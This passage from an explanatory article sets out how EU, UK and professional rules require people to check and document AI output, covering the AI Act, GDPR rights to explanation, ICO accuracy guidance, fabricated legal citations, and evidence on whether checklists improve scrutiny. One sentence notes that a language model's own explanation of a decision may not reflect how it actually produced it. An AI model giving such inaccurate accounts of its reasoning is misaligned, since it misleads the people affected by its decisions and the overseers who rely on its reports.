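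Some office uses will fall under the high-risk rules without employees noticing. Suppose a personnel department instructs a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and under Article 25 a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. From December 2027 the department might have to supply the logs and documentation that it would otherwise expect from its supplier.

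### Decisions and claims about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data, whatever the technology. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, but they can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

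The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied that let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might help. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

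A company that let a language model reject applicants automatically would have the same duty. Publishing the model's parameters would not satisfy that duty, and the model's own explanation might not reflect how it produced the decision. The company could instead rerun the application several times with a higher income and report how often the result changed. This would give the applicant something to act on, although it might not fully describe the principles behind the decision.

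The GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't apply when a person makes the final decision, although in 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended them to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act will matter most in cases those rules don't cover, such as when a recruiter uses an AI ranking but chooses the candidate. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because it is "in the shadow" of the GDPR right and partly because it covers only high-risk systems.

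Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) holds that how accurate a model's output must be depends on what the model is for. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* (2024) gives the example of a model that summarises customer complaints, which must be accurate, but says one that suggests storylines for games need not be. Developers should tell their customers how accurate a model is, and deployers should pass this on to users and monitor how they use the model. The accuracy principle would cover a claim in the briefing that a competitor's finance director had resigned, but not a claim about the competitor's turnover, which isn't normally personal data.

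The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports that organisations disagreed about who should be responsible. Developers pointed to deployers and users because those groups decide what the model is for, while a respondent from finance considered developers primarily accountable for output quality. One law firm feared that if disclaimers were enough to comply, developers would put less effort into accuracy. The ICO had suggested technical measures such as labels and confidence scores, but received little evidence on whether they work in practice.

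### Lawyers, auditors and public bodies

Professional rules cover many documents that the AI Act does not. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025 the High Court in London went further, ruling that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In one of the two cases before the court, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

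Auditors already have to keep something close to the record described above. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires enough documentation for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The documentation must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. If an audit team uses AI to summarise a client's contracts, it would find it hard to meet this standard with the summary alone.

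The UK government's *AI Playbook* (February 2025) tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Central government departments must publish information about algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published entries in January 2025. These entries describe tools, so they wouldn't show who had checked a particular briefing. A tool that only helps officials with internal drafts may not need an entry.

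### Does paperwork improve checking?

All this could produce a lot of paperwork without much scrutiny. A manager can tick 40 boxes in two minutes, and the file will look the same as if they had spent a day on it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter makes a similar objection to oversight rules. He warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is reviewing the AI's decisions.

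No study seems to have compared error rates between offices that keep detailed records of AI output and offices that don't. The evidence on disclosure is also indirect, since a reader who trusts a document less after learning that AI helped with it won't necessarily check it.

Older research on automation gives some support to record-keeping. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. A list of checks might have a similar effect if reviewers expect somebody to question them about it, but probably not if it goes straight into an archive.

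Experience with surgical checklists is less encouraging. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff started using one. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used checklists, and nearly all reported high compliance. But a 2014 study of 101 of these hospitals found no significant fall in deaths; the rate was 0.71% before they adopted checklists and 0.65% after. Some staff may have completed the form without properly doing the checks, though the study couldn't establish this.

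Organisations may also record the wrong things. A log of how often employees use a tool, for example, doesn't show how the tool affects the quality of their work. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

A record of checks makes it possible to test the checkers, because it shows which claims each person vouched for. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and a manager marks every claim as checked without opening a source. A colleague who rechecks 60 of those claims at random should find about three false ones, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the manager had caught 80% of the false claims, the colleague would find only about 0.6 on average. One missed error would therefore prove little, but three or four would justify a conversation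 about how the manager checks and how much time they have for it.
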